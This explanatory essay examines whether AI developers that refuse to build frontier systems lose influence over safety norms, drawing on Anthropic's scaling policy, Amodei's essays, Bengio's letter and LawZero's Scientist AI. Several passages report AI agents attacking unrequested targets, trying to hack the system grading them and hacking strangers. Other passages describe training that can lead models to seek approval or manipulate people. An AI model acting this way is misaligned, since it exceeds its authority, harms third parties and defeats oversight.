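# Does refusing to build frontier AI forfeit influence over safety norms?

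## Kinds of abstention and kinds of influence

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and only a handful of companies train such systems. Suppose one of those companies believes its next model is dangerous but knows its rivals will train theirs regardless. Training the model would add to the danger, but if the company stops, a rival may create the danger anyway and the company may lose its say on safety. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether refusing to build frontier AI means giving up influence over safety norms, which are the expectations, from voluntary habits to statutes, about how developers should build, test and release AI.

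*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the voluntary framework for catastrophic risk of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In it, the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what its rivals did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026.

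On 30 November 2026, Anthropic unilaterally delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). Six weeks is a mild but real test of the dilemma. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because only a few months usually separate the American AI companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

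### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places models from two American companies, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of the capabilities index maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Fable 5.2's score of 174 was a record when *The Epoch Brief* reported it in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Google is close behind with Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166 in October. An earlier *Epoch Brief* called that the nearest Google had come to the frontier since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

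Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the leading proprietary models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag by counting the days since a proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap is probably wider, because the count covers only public models and laboratories may have reached those scores earlier in private. Even so, several of the major open-weight models came out between two and six months behind the leaders. If a company stopped for half a year, a model close to its present level of capability would probably be free to download before it started again.

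### Five ways of not building

The most common reason for not building a frontier system is a lack of chips and money, which rules out most states and nearly all firms. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that has influence in markets or rule-making but hosts no frontier developer. It counts a developer as frontier if it has trained a model using an estimated total of more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in a Californian statute. France and Canada count as middle powers because the general-purpose models that Mistral and Cohere train and release there fall below that threshold.

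Principled abstention, by contrast, means that an actor could build frontier systems, or help build them, but decides not to on grounds of safety or ethics. The simplest case is an engineer who turns down a job at a frontier developer. For states, the usual comparison is with nuclear weapons. Japan has latent capability, which means it could build a weapon fairly quickly but has not built one.

A developer can also train models but deliberately stay behind the leaders, which lets it keep its staff, income and research while doing less to push the frontier forward. Outsiders can hardly check a claim to be doing this, because a three-month lag looks the same whether it comes from restraint or from a shortage of chips. Anthropic's policy contains a related promise, which could require the company to give up a lead but not to fall behind. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable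 model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

By a unilateral pause, most people mean that a developer which has already built frontier AI stops, whether or not its competitors do. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike those who were never able to build, a company that stopped would still have trained models, experienced staff and paying customers, at least for a while, and it could start again. How quickly it would lose these advantages matters a good deal to the argument, and the lags above suggest that the advantage from its models would last months rather than years.

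Finally, a person can leave an organisation that continues building. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns and later spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters. A resignation's effect on the work depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same job. Its effect on the person's influence is separate, since they can lose a voice inside the company and gain an audience outside it.

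### Five channels of influence

An actor can affect safety norms by setting the agenda, which means raising a question that companies and governments feel they have to answer. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July 2026 petition that asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down. When Amodei published an essay in September calling for slower progress, he linked to the petition and adopted its phrase "pacing the frontier". The signatories were builders, but people who don't build AI can also petition.

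Writing rules is a more direct way to influence safety norms, and it is available mostly to states. The European Union hosts no frontier developer, but it is the only one of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues examined that legally requires companies developing models to carry out evaluations.

A company leads by example when rivals copy its practices. Amodei calls this the "race to the top", competition in which one company's safety practices push others to match them. Anthropic has written a version of this into its own policy. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it does not promise to delay a model in the meantime. The policy's wording covers only competitors. A company that had left the field would have no safeguards in use for anyone to copy.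 One that had fallen behind would keep some of this influence, since Amodei thinks the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

Holding information matters because much of what affects safety happens inside companies. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in autumn 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News reported this finding alongside the training delay. METR didn't have to build a frontier model to learn this, but it did need Anthropic's invitation.

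The bluntest kind of influence is the power to block or punish. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls (Brookings, 2026, *Middle power AI agency*). Some states without a frontier developer could also use this kind of power. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chip-making machines, materials and memory that American AI depends on, although Brookings advises them against using those supplies to exert pressure.

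Of the five kinds of influence, setting an example most clearly requires a company that builds frontier AI. Legal authority and control of supplies don't depend on building it, and a well-timed protest costs a tiny fraction of what a training run does.

### Compared with what?

Influence here means the difference an actor makes to which norms others adopt and obey, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a testing rule has a 60 per cent chance of becoming law without a certain company's support and a 65 per cent chance with it. If the rule passes, the company can truthfully say that it backed the rule, sat on the committee and got what it wanted, but it raised the chance of passage by only five percentage points. By refusing to build, the company would lose only the influence it couldn't exert from outside. If it could have raised the chance by three points from outside,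 it would lose two points of influence by refusing.

Amodei makes this kind of case, arguing that by building carefully, Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company did not exist. That is the right sort of comparison, but it addresses whether to found Anthropic, which is a slightly different question from whether it should stop now. If a company stops after six years in the field, its published research remains available and its rivals may keep any habits they have picked up, so the world does not return to what it would have been without the company. Founding Anthropic and stopping now could therefore both be good ideas. Amodei also grants that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so a builder can improve safety norms and still leave everyone with less time to apply them.

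The order of events is weak evidence too. On 19 November 2026 more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Eleven days later Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a significantly more powerful model help build the next one. Nolan presents the proposal as an answer to some of the critics' concerns, and it may have been. But in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had already given recursive self-improvement as the first of his two reasons for slowing down, so part of the proposal was probably in development before the protest.

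A seat in a meeting is even weaker evidence of influence. Hosts tend to invite people who already matter or already agree, and a guest may change nothing. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Brookings calls it useful but shaped by American interests in the competition with China. It cites a draft State Department letter, obtained by Reuters, that would bar signatories from belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Nobody outside the department knows whether officials will send the letter. If they do, signing will restrict a government at least as much as it gives that government a say.

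None of this shows whether an influential actor pushes norms in a good direction, since a builder may use its influence to promote rules that suit builders. Amodei's September plan won favourable responses from the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, which looks like considerable influence. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was then winning the race it proposed to slow, and asked whether the AI industry should be permitted to regulate itself at all.

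### Most non-builders had no choice

Nearly all of those who do not build frontier AI could not have built it, so how much influence they have is weak evidence of what refusing to build forfeits. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Private AI investment in the United States came to nearly $286 billion in 2025, and Brookings concludes that no middle power can match either leader across the full range of AI technology. South Korea, one of the stronger countries after those two, produced eight models on Epoch AI's list of notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

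A state that is short of chips and capital is likely to be weak in negotiations about AI for the same reasons that it has no frontier developer. Its weakness is therefore little evidence of what would happen to a company that had the chips but chose not to build frontier AI. This is a selection problem, because the states available for study did not choose to abstain.

The resulting error could go in either direction. An actor able to build has expertise and a credible option of starting (or restarting) that rivals must take into account, so judging from states that lack both will tend to overstate the influence it would lose by refusing. But states have powers that no company has. Brookings observes that access to the European market has changed the behaviour of large American technology companies, and a laboratory that stops training models has no comparable market to close. Predicting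 such a laboratory's influence from the European Union's record would therefore understate what it would lose by refusing. The refusers who did have a choice are also a skewed sample. Coxon's resignation made the news, but an engineer who quietly declines an offer leaves no record, and neither do would-be founders who decide against starting a company.

### The positions

Those who favour staying at the frontier argue that a developer which stops hands the lead to less careful rivals and loses the means to improve their conduct. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by a single laboratory would change who leads but would not bring about the wider deliberation it considered necessary (Quartz, 2026). Those who favour refusing argue that building adds to the danger and to the race, and that people can shape norms from outside through law, public argument and independent scrutiny. An intermediate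 view is that influence depends on the leverage an abstainer retains, such as a market, control over part of the supply chain, inside knowledge or a credible ability to resume. On this view, the same refusal could deprive one actor of nearly all its influence and another of very little.

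## The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic has argued for staying at the frontier since 2023, and Amodei's two essays of autumn 2026 restate the argument. In numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. Powerful AI will arrive whether or not any one developer refuses to build it.
2. Safety research needs the most capable models.
3. Leading developers shape how other developers behave.
4. Governments listen to those who build.
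5. So a careful developer that withdraws leaves the field to less careful ones.

The argument for staying at the frontier appeals most to people who think AI is dangerous, because they have the most to fear from a careless developer.

### From safety research to pacing

In 2023 the case relied mainly on the second premise. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement of its strategy, Anthropic wrote that it existed largely because somebody had to do safety research on frontier systems. It argued that large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly as they grow, so lessons from a small model may not carry over. The company also doubted that researchers could get far by theory alone, since they might spend years on problems that never arise and miss the ones that do. It granted that smaller models could conceivably have been good enough for this work, but didn't believe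 they were.

Anthropic conceded that this forced a difficult trade-off. If safety research requires large models, people worried about AI have a reason to build them, but doing so may speed up what they fear. If they hold back too much, they study systems far behind the ones that matter. One reader asked why Anthropic had released Claude to the public, since this seemed only to intensify the race, and suggested that the company should say so if the aim was to pay for research. The question was fair, because a company can study a model without selling it.

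Staying at the frontier takes far more money than it used to. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that training a leading system cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticizes the company for its $500 billion worth of deals for computing power. Only a company with enormous sales, or investors who expect them, can stay at the frontier at such prices.

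In his September essay, Amodei describes a "middle way" between refusing to build AI, which would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it recklessly fast. The plan was for Anthropic to build carefully, succeed commercially and get companies to compete on safety. By the time he wrote the essay, he had decided that this was no longer enough and that the whole field had to slow down. Besides recursive self-improvement, he cited an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

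He still thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, in his view, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and the other two require agreement from other companies and governments.

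In the November essay, Amodei returns to why Anthropic exists and argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it, so how to build it matters as well as whether to. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. None of these reasons depends on Anthropic influencing its rivals' safety practices; the argument for that influence is the race to the top.

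### How a race to the top works

Amodei describes three ways a careful company can influence the industry. It can invent and publish safety techniques that other companies can adopt without repeating the research. Its responsible practices can attract the best staff, which gives rivals a reason to match those practices. And it can publish detailed analyses of the risks to help the public and its representatives oversee the industry.

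His example concerns the second mechanism. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. Whenever such a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Because firms respond to this pressure without anyone coordinating them, he compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it.

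The mechanism is plausible. Karpf notes that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries, and a practice that wins over a few such people is cheap by comparison. But Amodei doesn't say what X was or which companies took an interest, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may cite X because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much X matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

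Amodei admits to "a real tension" because a leader has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he grants that a company behind the leader keeps some of that influence. Mowshowitz takes these admissions together and argues that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top on safety. That is a bad trade-off if the "top" is still far from safe enough, as he believes, and a worse one if a company can encourage the race to the top without leading the field.

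### The argument against pausing alone

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) added the argument that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. The argument rests on a premise in the policy's introduction that society should care about the total risk from all developers rather than the risk from any one of them. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic expects to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

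Suppose, hypothetically, that five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the total risk about 9.6 per cent. If one stops and the others carry on unchanged, the total falls to about 7.8 per cent. To cancel that benefit, each of the other four would have to become about a quarter more dangerous, going from 2 per cent to 2.5. But if the developer that stopped had been twice as safe as the rest, at 1 per cent, a rise of only about an eighth in the others' risk would cancel the benefit. The case for staying is therefore more plausible for a company that really is safer than its rivals. It also depends on how much more dangerous the others become when a careful company leaves, which is an empirical question.

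Under the same policy, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by marginal risk analysis, its term for the argument that its own systems look less risky given the risks that other systems pose anyway. But every developer can make this argument at the same time. If each of the five developers in the example argued that its own departure would remove less than two points from a total of nearly ten, all five would carry on.

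Anthropic has put some checks on this reasoning. If it judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal argument, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in its risk report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report.

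Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The companies do face pressure to defect. Axios reported in July that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI, and that American laboratories and policymakers feared a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China.

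Anthropic's own promises, however, fit what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which everyone prefers restraint provided the others show it too. Anthropic says that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have catastrophic risk under control, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay its own models until it can. A player in a true prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to keep that promise, since it would still do better by defecting. A proposal summarised by Fudan University also resembles a stag hunt, since well-resourced laboratories in several countries would suspend work together, subject to effective verification. But Anthropic warns that it will often have too little information to tell whether the conditions for its promises hold, so without better verification its promise to match competitors' safeguards might never take effect.

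### The version for states

Governments also argue that a country without frontier developers must live with rules and values that others have chosen. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 urged Britain to become "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". It argued that the people and countries who decide how AI systems operate, what values they reflect and how to make them safe will have huge influence over everyone's lives, and that Britain therefore needed national champions at the frontier. The plan called for a new unit to offer AI companies investment, sites for computing, public data and help with recruiting from abroad. In exchange, the unit was to secure for the UK a share of the economic gains and influence over the governance of frontier AI.

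In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic applies similar reasoning to political systems. It argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that if they do, they can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

A government that hosts a frontier developer has a power that others lack. Washington showed this in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* (2026), recalls that a much-discussed scenario, *Europe 2031*, had come out one day before Europe lost access. In it, a European civil servant cannot persuade her superiors to invest faster in AI, and by the end the European Union is close to breaking up. The timing made the scenario look prescient, but Europe lost only the use of two products in June. It kept its power to make rules for companies that sell there, so the episode is better evidence of Europe's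 dependence on foreign suppliers than of its influence over safety norms.

Caudron wants Europe to leave the race and concentrate on putting AI to good use, which he thinks requires the most useful models rather than the most powerful. He calls the argument that someone else will build it anyway "nonsense", because no superpower could use AI as a weapon of domination without bringing down the world order. This addresses the fear of what others would do with powerful AI, but gives no reason to think they won't build it. A careless developer could also cause a disaster without anyone meaning to use AI as a weapon.

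### Leading, keeping up or having access

Being first, being close behind and merely being able to use the best models are different goals, and the premises support them to different degrees. The first premise, that others will build powerful AI anyway, supports none of them. It implies that refusing won't prevent powerful AI, but not that joining in does any good. The premise is also about one developer acting alone. In his plan for pacing, Amodei assumes that companies and governments together can change the speed of progress. If they can, a leading company helps to determine when powerful AI arrives, even if its arrival is certain.

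To study capable models, researchers mostly need access to them. Examining a model's inner workings requires its trained parameters, and anyone can download those of open-weight models that trail the leaders by about three months. Amodei's September essay strengthens the case for stopping, because a company that gave up training today would already own a share of the "gold mine". But his comparison with bacteria weakens it. If researchers could learn so little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, then today's models may soon be poor guides to their successors, and a laboratory that had stopped for good would depend on its rivals for anything newer. Open-weight models also reveal less about the training process, where some of the problems arise. The need for capable models to study is therefore a reason to stay within some distance of the frontier, or to have very deep access to the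 models of those who do, but not a reason to be first.

For states, the same distinction shapes *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), a proposal from a group of independent experts. It calls guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial and identifies two ways to get it, securing access to foreign systems or developing European ones. It concentrates on the first because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. But access is a weaker substitute if the aim is also to have a say over safety, since a customer can use a model without any part in how its developer trained it.

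Publishing techniques is the mechanism, among Amodei's three, that depends least on how close a company is to the frontier. A university could do it, although *Core Views* reasonably argues that someone also has to build the latest safety research into real systems. Competing for staff works only if the best candidates seriously consider the company, which probably means it has to be near the frontier. Public analysis of risk requires inside information, which outside evaluators can sometimes get by invitation.

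The case for being first rests on the claim that the leading company has more influence. In an October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. This is compatible with his November footnote, since a company can be at the frontier without leading. Anthropic had gone further in September, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark Amodei later agreed "could have been handled better". The stronger claim matters because only the influence a company gains by being first rather than second can justify the extra speed that comes with it. If second place provides most of the influence, the argument favours slowing down until someone else is ahead.

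Evidence that governments listen to companies building frontier AI came on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact, which President Trump called "morally binding", asks for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that under its terms the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The signatories plainly had access to the president, but a company did not have to lead the field to be included, since Meta and xAI did not lead it and Nvidia mainly supplies the others. Taking part also did not get Anthropic what it most wanted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, signed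 a pact to press ahead and stressed to reporters that it was only "a start". A government also has an obvious reason to invite the companies whose behaviour worries it, whether or not it values their advice.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that the company that stays is, and will remain, more careful than those that would replace it. Amodei himself says that Anthropic has had incidents similar to the one at OpenAI, though less severe. Calvin's list includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed incidents of Claude hacking strangers to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Both examples suggest that the difference in care may be smaller than the argument requires, though neither shows that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals.

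### Could anything count against it?

An AI company that follows this argument does roughly what its investors would want anyway. That doesn't make the argument false, but it is a reason to ask for better evidence than usual. Anthropic came close to saying so in 2023, when it wrote of its expectations about rapid progress that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern gives way to commercial ambition, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Basu reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company, by contrast, would put off its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

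Karpf also objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because the government would require its rivals to do the testing and auditing it already does, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a company might adopt a practice and then ask for it to become law whether it sincerely thought the practice worthwhile or wanted an advantage. The second is stronger, because Anthropic announced in 2023 that it would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they could meet safety standards, and in February 2026 it gave up its commitment to pause.

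Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly made sacrifices for its principles. His examples from the past year include supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, adopting strict safeguards against biological misuse, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He accepts that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them were schemes, but says that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act as it did. Sacrifices like these are good evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but much weaker evidence that staying at the frontier lowers the total risk, because a sincere company can be wrong about its own effect on others.

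It's also hard to say what would show that the strategy had failed. If rivals copy Anthropic's safeguards, the race to the top is working, but if they don't, that becomes a stronger reason to have a careful developer at the frontier. Anthropic did say in *Core Views* that it would change course in a "pessimistic scenario", where safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe. Its role would then be to gather the evidence and warn others. But it expected that if its research went well, its models would appear aligned even under very hard tests, and it acknowledged that this could mean either a very optimistic situation or one of the most pessimistic ones. It hoped that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would make telling the two apart "merely very difficult" instead of nearly impossible.

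Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe in safe AI is the clearest exit condition, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument against pausing alone. If the least careful developers set the pace whenever a careful one stops, they will also do so if AI turns out to be impossible to make safe. Stopping would then help only if it moved governments or rivals to act, as it might if a company gave up a fortune to raise the alarm. But if that would work, a company can exert influence by leaving the frontier, and the best time to leave may be before it is certain that AI cannot be safe.

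## The case for refusing to build

Two claims support refusing to build frontier AI. One is that people who refuse keep or even gain influence over safety norms. The other is that refusing can be right even when they lose that influence. If the world ignored someone who refused, that would count against the first claim but not the second.

### What a refusal tells other people

An AI company that warns about its own product has a credibility problem, because calling the product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, won the Turing Award for helping develop deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered in September 2026, he said he understood why many people suspected the companies of a marketing stunt, though he thought the dangers were real.

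A refusal is harder to dismiss when it requires a large sacrifice. Economists call this a costly signal, an act a person would be unlikely to take unless they believed what they were saying. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic before any of his shares vested, made this point himself in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

Giving up a fortune in protest can be much stronger evidence of belief than a public warning, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a given AI insider truly believes the technology could be catastrophic. Suppose also that 90 per cent of chief executives who believe this warn the public, and that 50 per cent of those who don't believe it do so for the publicity. A warning then raises the observer's estimate only to about 44 per cent. But if 20 per cent of believers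 would resign and give up a fortune in protest, compared with 2 per cent of non-believers, a resignation raises the estimate to about 81 per cent.

In the same example, 80 per cent of believers keep their jobs, so one person's decision to stay lowers the estimate only slightly, from 30 to 26 per cent. But thousands of people stay, and some of them are well known for caring about safety. An outsider who wonders whether the race is reckless may reasonably assume they wouldn't take part if it were. Respected participants can therefore make the race look acceptable, whatever they do at work to make it safer.

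A refusal that requires sacrifice shows only what someone believes, and that belief deserves more weight if the person has seen the evidence. Someone who has never worked on a frontier model can still refuse, but usually gives up less and knows less about the danger. A company's refusal is also easy to misread. If a laboratory stopped training models while it was losing money, many people would assume it had run out of funds.

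### Bengio's appeal to staff

On 8 October 2026, Bengio published an open letter, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He begins by saying that for years he played down colleagues' warnings, telling himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning, because he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He changed his mind when ChatGPT showed him that the field was much closer than he had assumed to capable systems that nobody knows how to control.

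He says he doesn't judge those who stay, and he concedes that they have real reasons to, mainly their "access to vastly more information and resources than the public does". But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the two arguments he hears for racing: that China must not reach recursive self-improvement before the United States, and that each American company must get there first because only it would use the technology morally. He thinks no company or country is prepared to build AI safely. He doesn't expect enough government regulation in time, even though the companies ask for it.

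Bengio claims that insiders can't use their advantages to make AI safe enough. A researcher may know that a model is dangerous and have the computing power to study it, but still be unable to delay its release. In that case, the researcher has less influence to lose by leaving than the job seems to offer.

A serious objection is that the appeal will mostly persuade the researchers who are most likely to oppose reckless releases. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom would object to a reckless release. If half of those 100 leave, the laboratory loses 5 per cent of its researchers and half of its objectors. It can still train the model almost as fast, but fewer people will argue about whether it should. The result might be different if a large share of the staff left at once, since the laboratory would struggle to replace them all. But each researcher decides without knowing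 how many others will leave. A pledge that took effect only once enough colleagues had signed it would therefore work better than individual resignations.

No one still working at a frontier company appears to have published a direct answer to Bengio. The closest response came a month earlier, when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied to Coxon's claim that people building AI think it could kill everyone. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Hubinger said he and others at the company do worry about this. His reply shows that people can stay while believing the danger is real, and that a current employee can warn the public about it, but it doesn't show that their presence reduces the danger. In January, Bengio had told Fortune (2026) that many AI company leaders shared his concerns, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic still believed they had to stay at the frontier.

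The letter also contains a moral claim that doesn't depend on influence: "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, this would rule out joining a laboratory even if doing so halved the risk. It would also rule out many other activities, probably including Bengio's own project.

### A different way to build

That project is LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build another kind of AI instead of working at a frontier company. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to predict what is true without pursuing goals of its own. The design responds to how today's models are trained. They first learn to imitate human writing and then receive rewards for answers that people approve of. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the first stage can teach a model to copy human drives and the second can teach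 it to seek approval, and either can lead it to pursue goals nobody asked for.

LawZero proposes two changes to this training. The first is to teach the system the difference between "someone claimed that X is true" and "X is true", so that it treats human statements as evidence to explain and doesn't simply adopt the opinions and aims behind them. The second is never to reward the system for what happens in the world after it gives an answer, so that it has no incentive to manipulate people with its predictions. LawZero calls this property "consequence invariance".

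The main result is a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, but training doesn't encourage this and penalises the inaccurate probabilities this would require. LawZero acknowledges that the argument rests on assumptions that experiments haven't yet tested, and that it covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

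Bengio wants Scientist AI to act as a guardrail for other companies' agents. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes a system that estimates whether an agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm and rejects the action if it is. He also hopes to find out whether the same foundation could support safe agents. If that worked, LawZero might one day become a frontier developer itself, provided it raised enough money.

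LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it, less than a thousandth of the value of the computing deals for which Calvin criticises Anthropic. Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more. Canada had a motive besides safety. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) that the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity".

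Adoption is a harder problem for LawZero than funding. BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out that LawZero's guardrail will help only if the companies running AI agents use it. LawZero can invent a safeguard without building a frontier agent, but it still needs frontier developers to adopt it or governments to require it. The guardrail must also interpret an agent's actions well enough to detect harm, which may become difficult if the most capable agents get much further ahead of LawZero's predictor.

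### Three speakers at the Security Council

Bengio's career is probably the best evidence that someone can refuse to join a frontier company and still be heard. On 23 September 2026 he briefed the UN Security Council as co-chair of a scientific panel that the General Assembly had created. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, spoke after him. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first to focus specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Bengio had also briefed the Council in September 2025, when the other briefers were the UN Secretary-General and a professor of computer science, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

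All three men asked for similar measures. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, Altman called for rapid incident reporting and common standards, and Amodei called for common safety tests and a system to notify states of serious incidents. Bengio later wrote that the other two speeches were very similar to his.

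But Bengio's proposals went further than those Xinhua attributes to either chief executive. He wanted governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicines and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. Developers would also have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as to release. Such rules would be expensive for a frontier developer but would cost Bengio very little, which is what people mean when they say that an abstainer has no product to defend. Karpf suspects that Amodei's proposals all happen to suit his company. That suspicion is harder to direct at someone with no frontier model to sell.

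Bengio does have an interest in what he recommends, through LawZero. He asked the Council for technical solutions that make AI "safe by design", guaranteed by international agreements, and LawZero is developing that kind of technology. It lists the chip company Nvidia among its supporters, and in his October letter Bengio asks researchers to work for projects like his. LawZero has no shareholders, so its interest is much weaker than that of a company with a share price.

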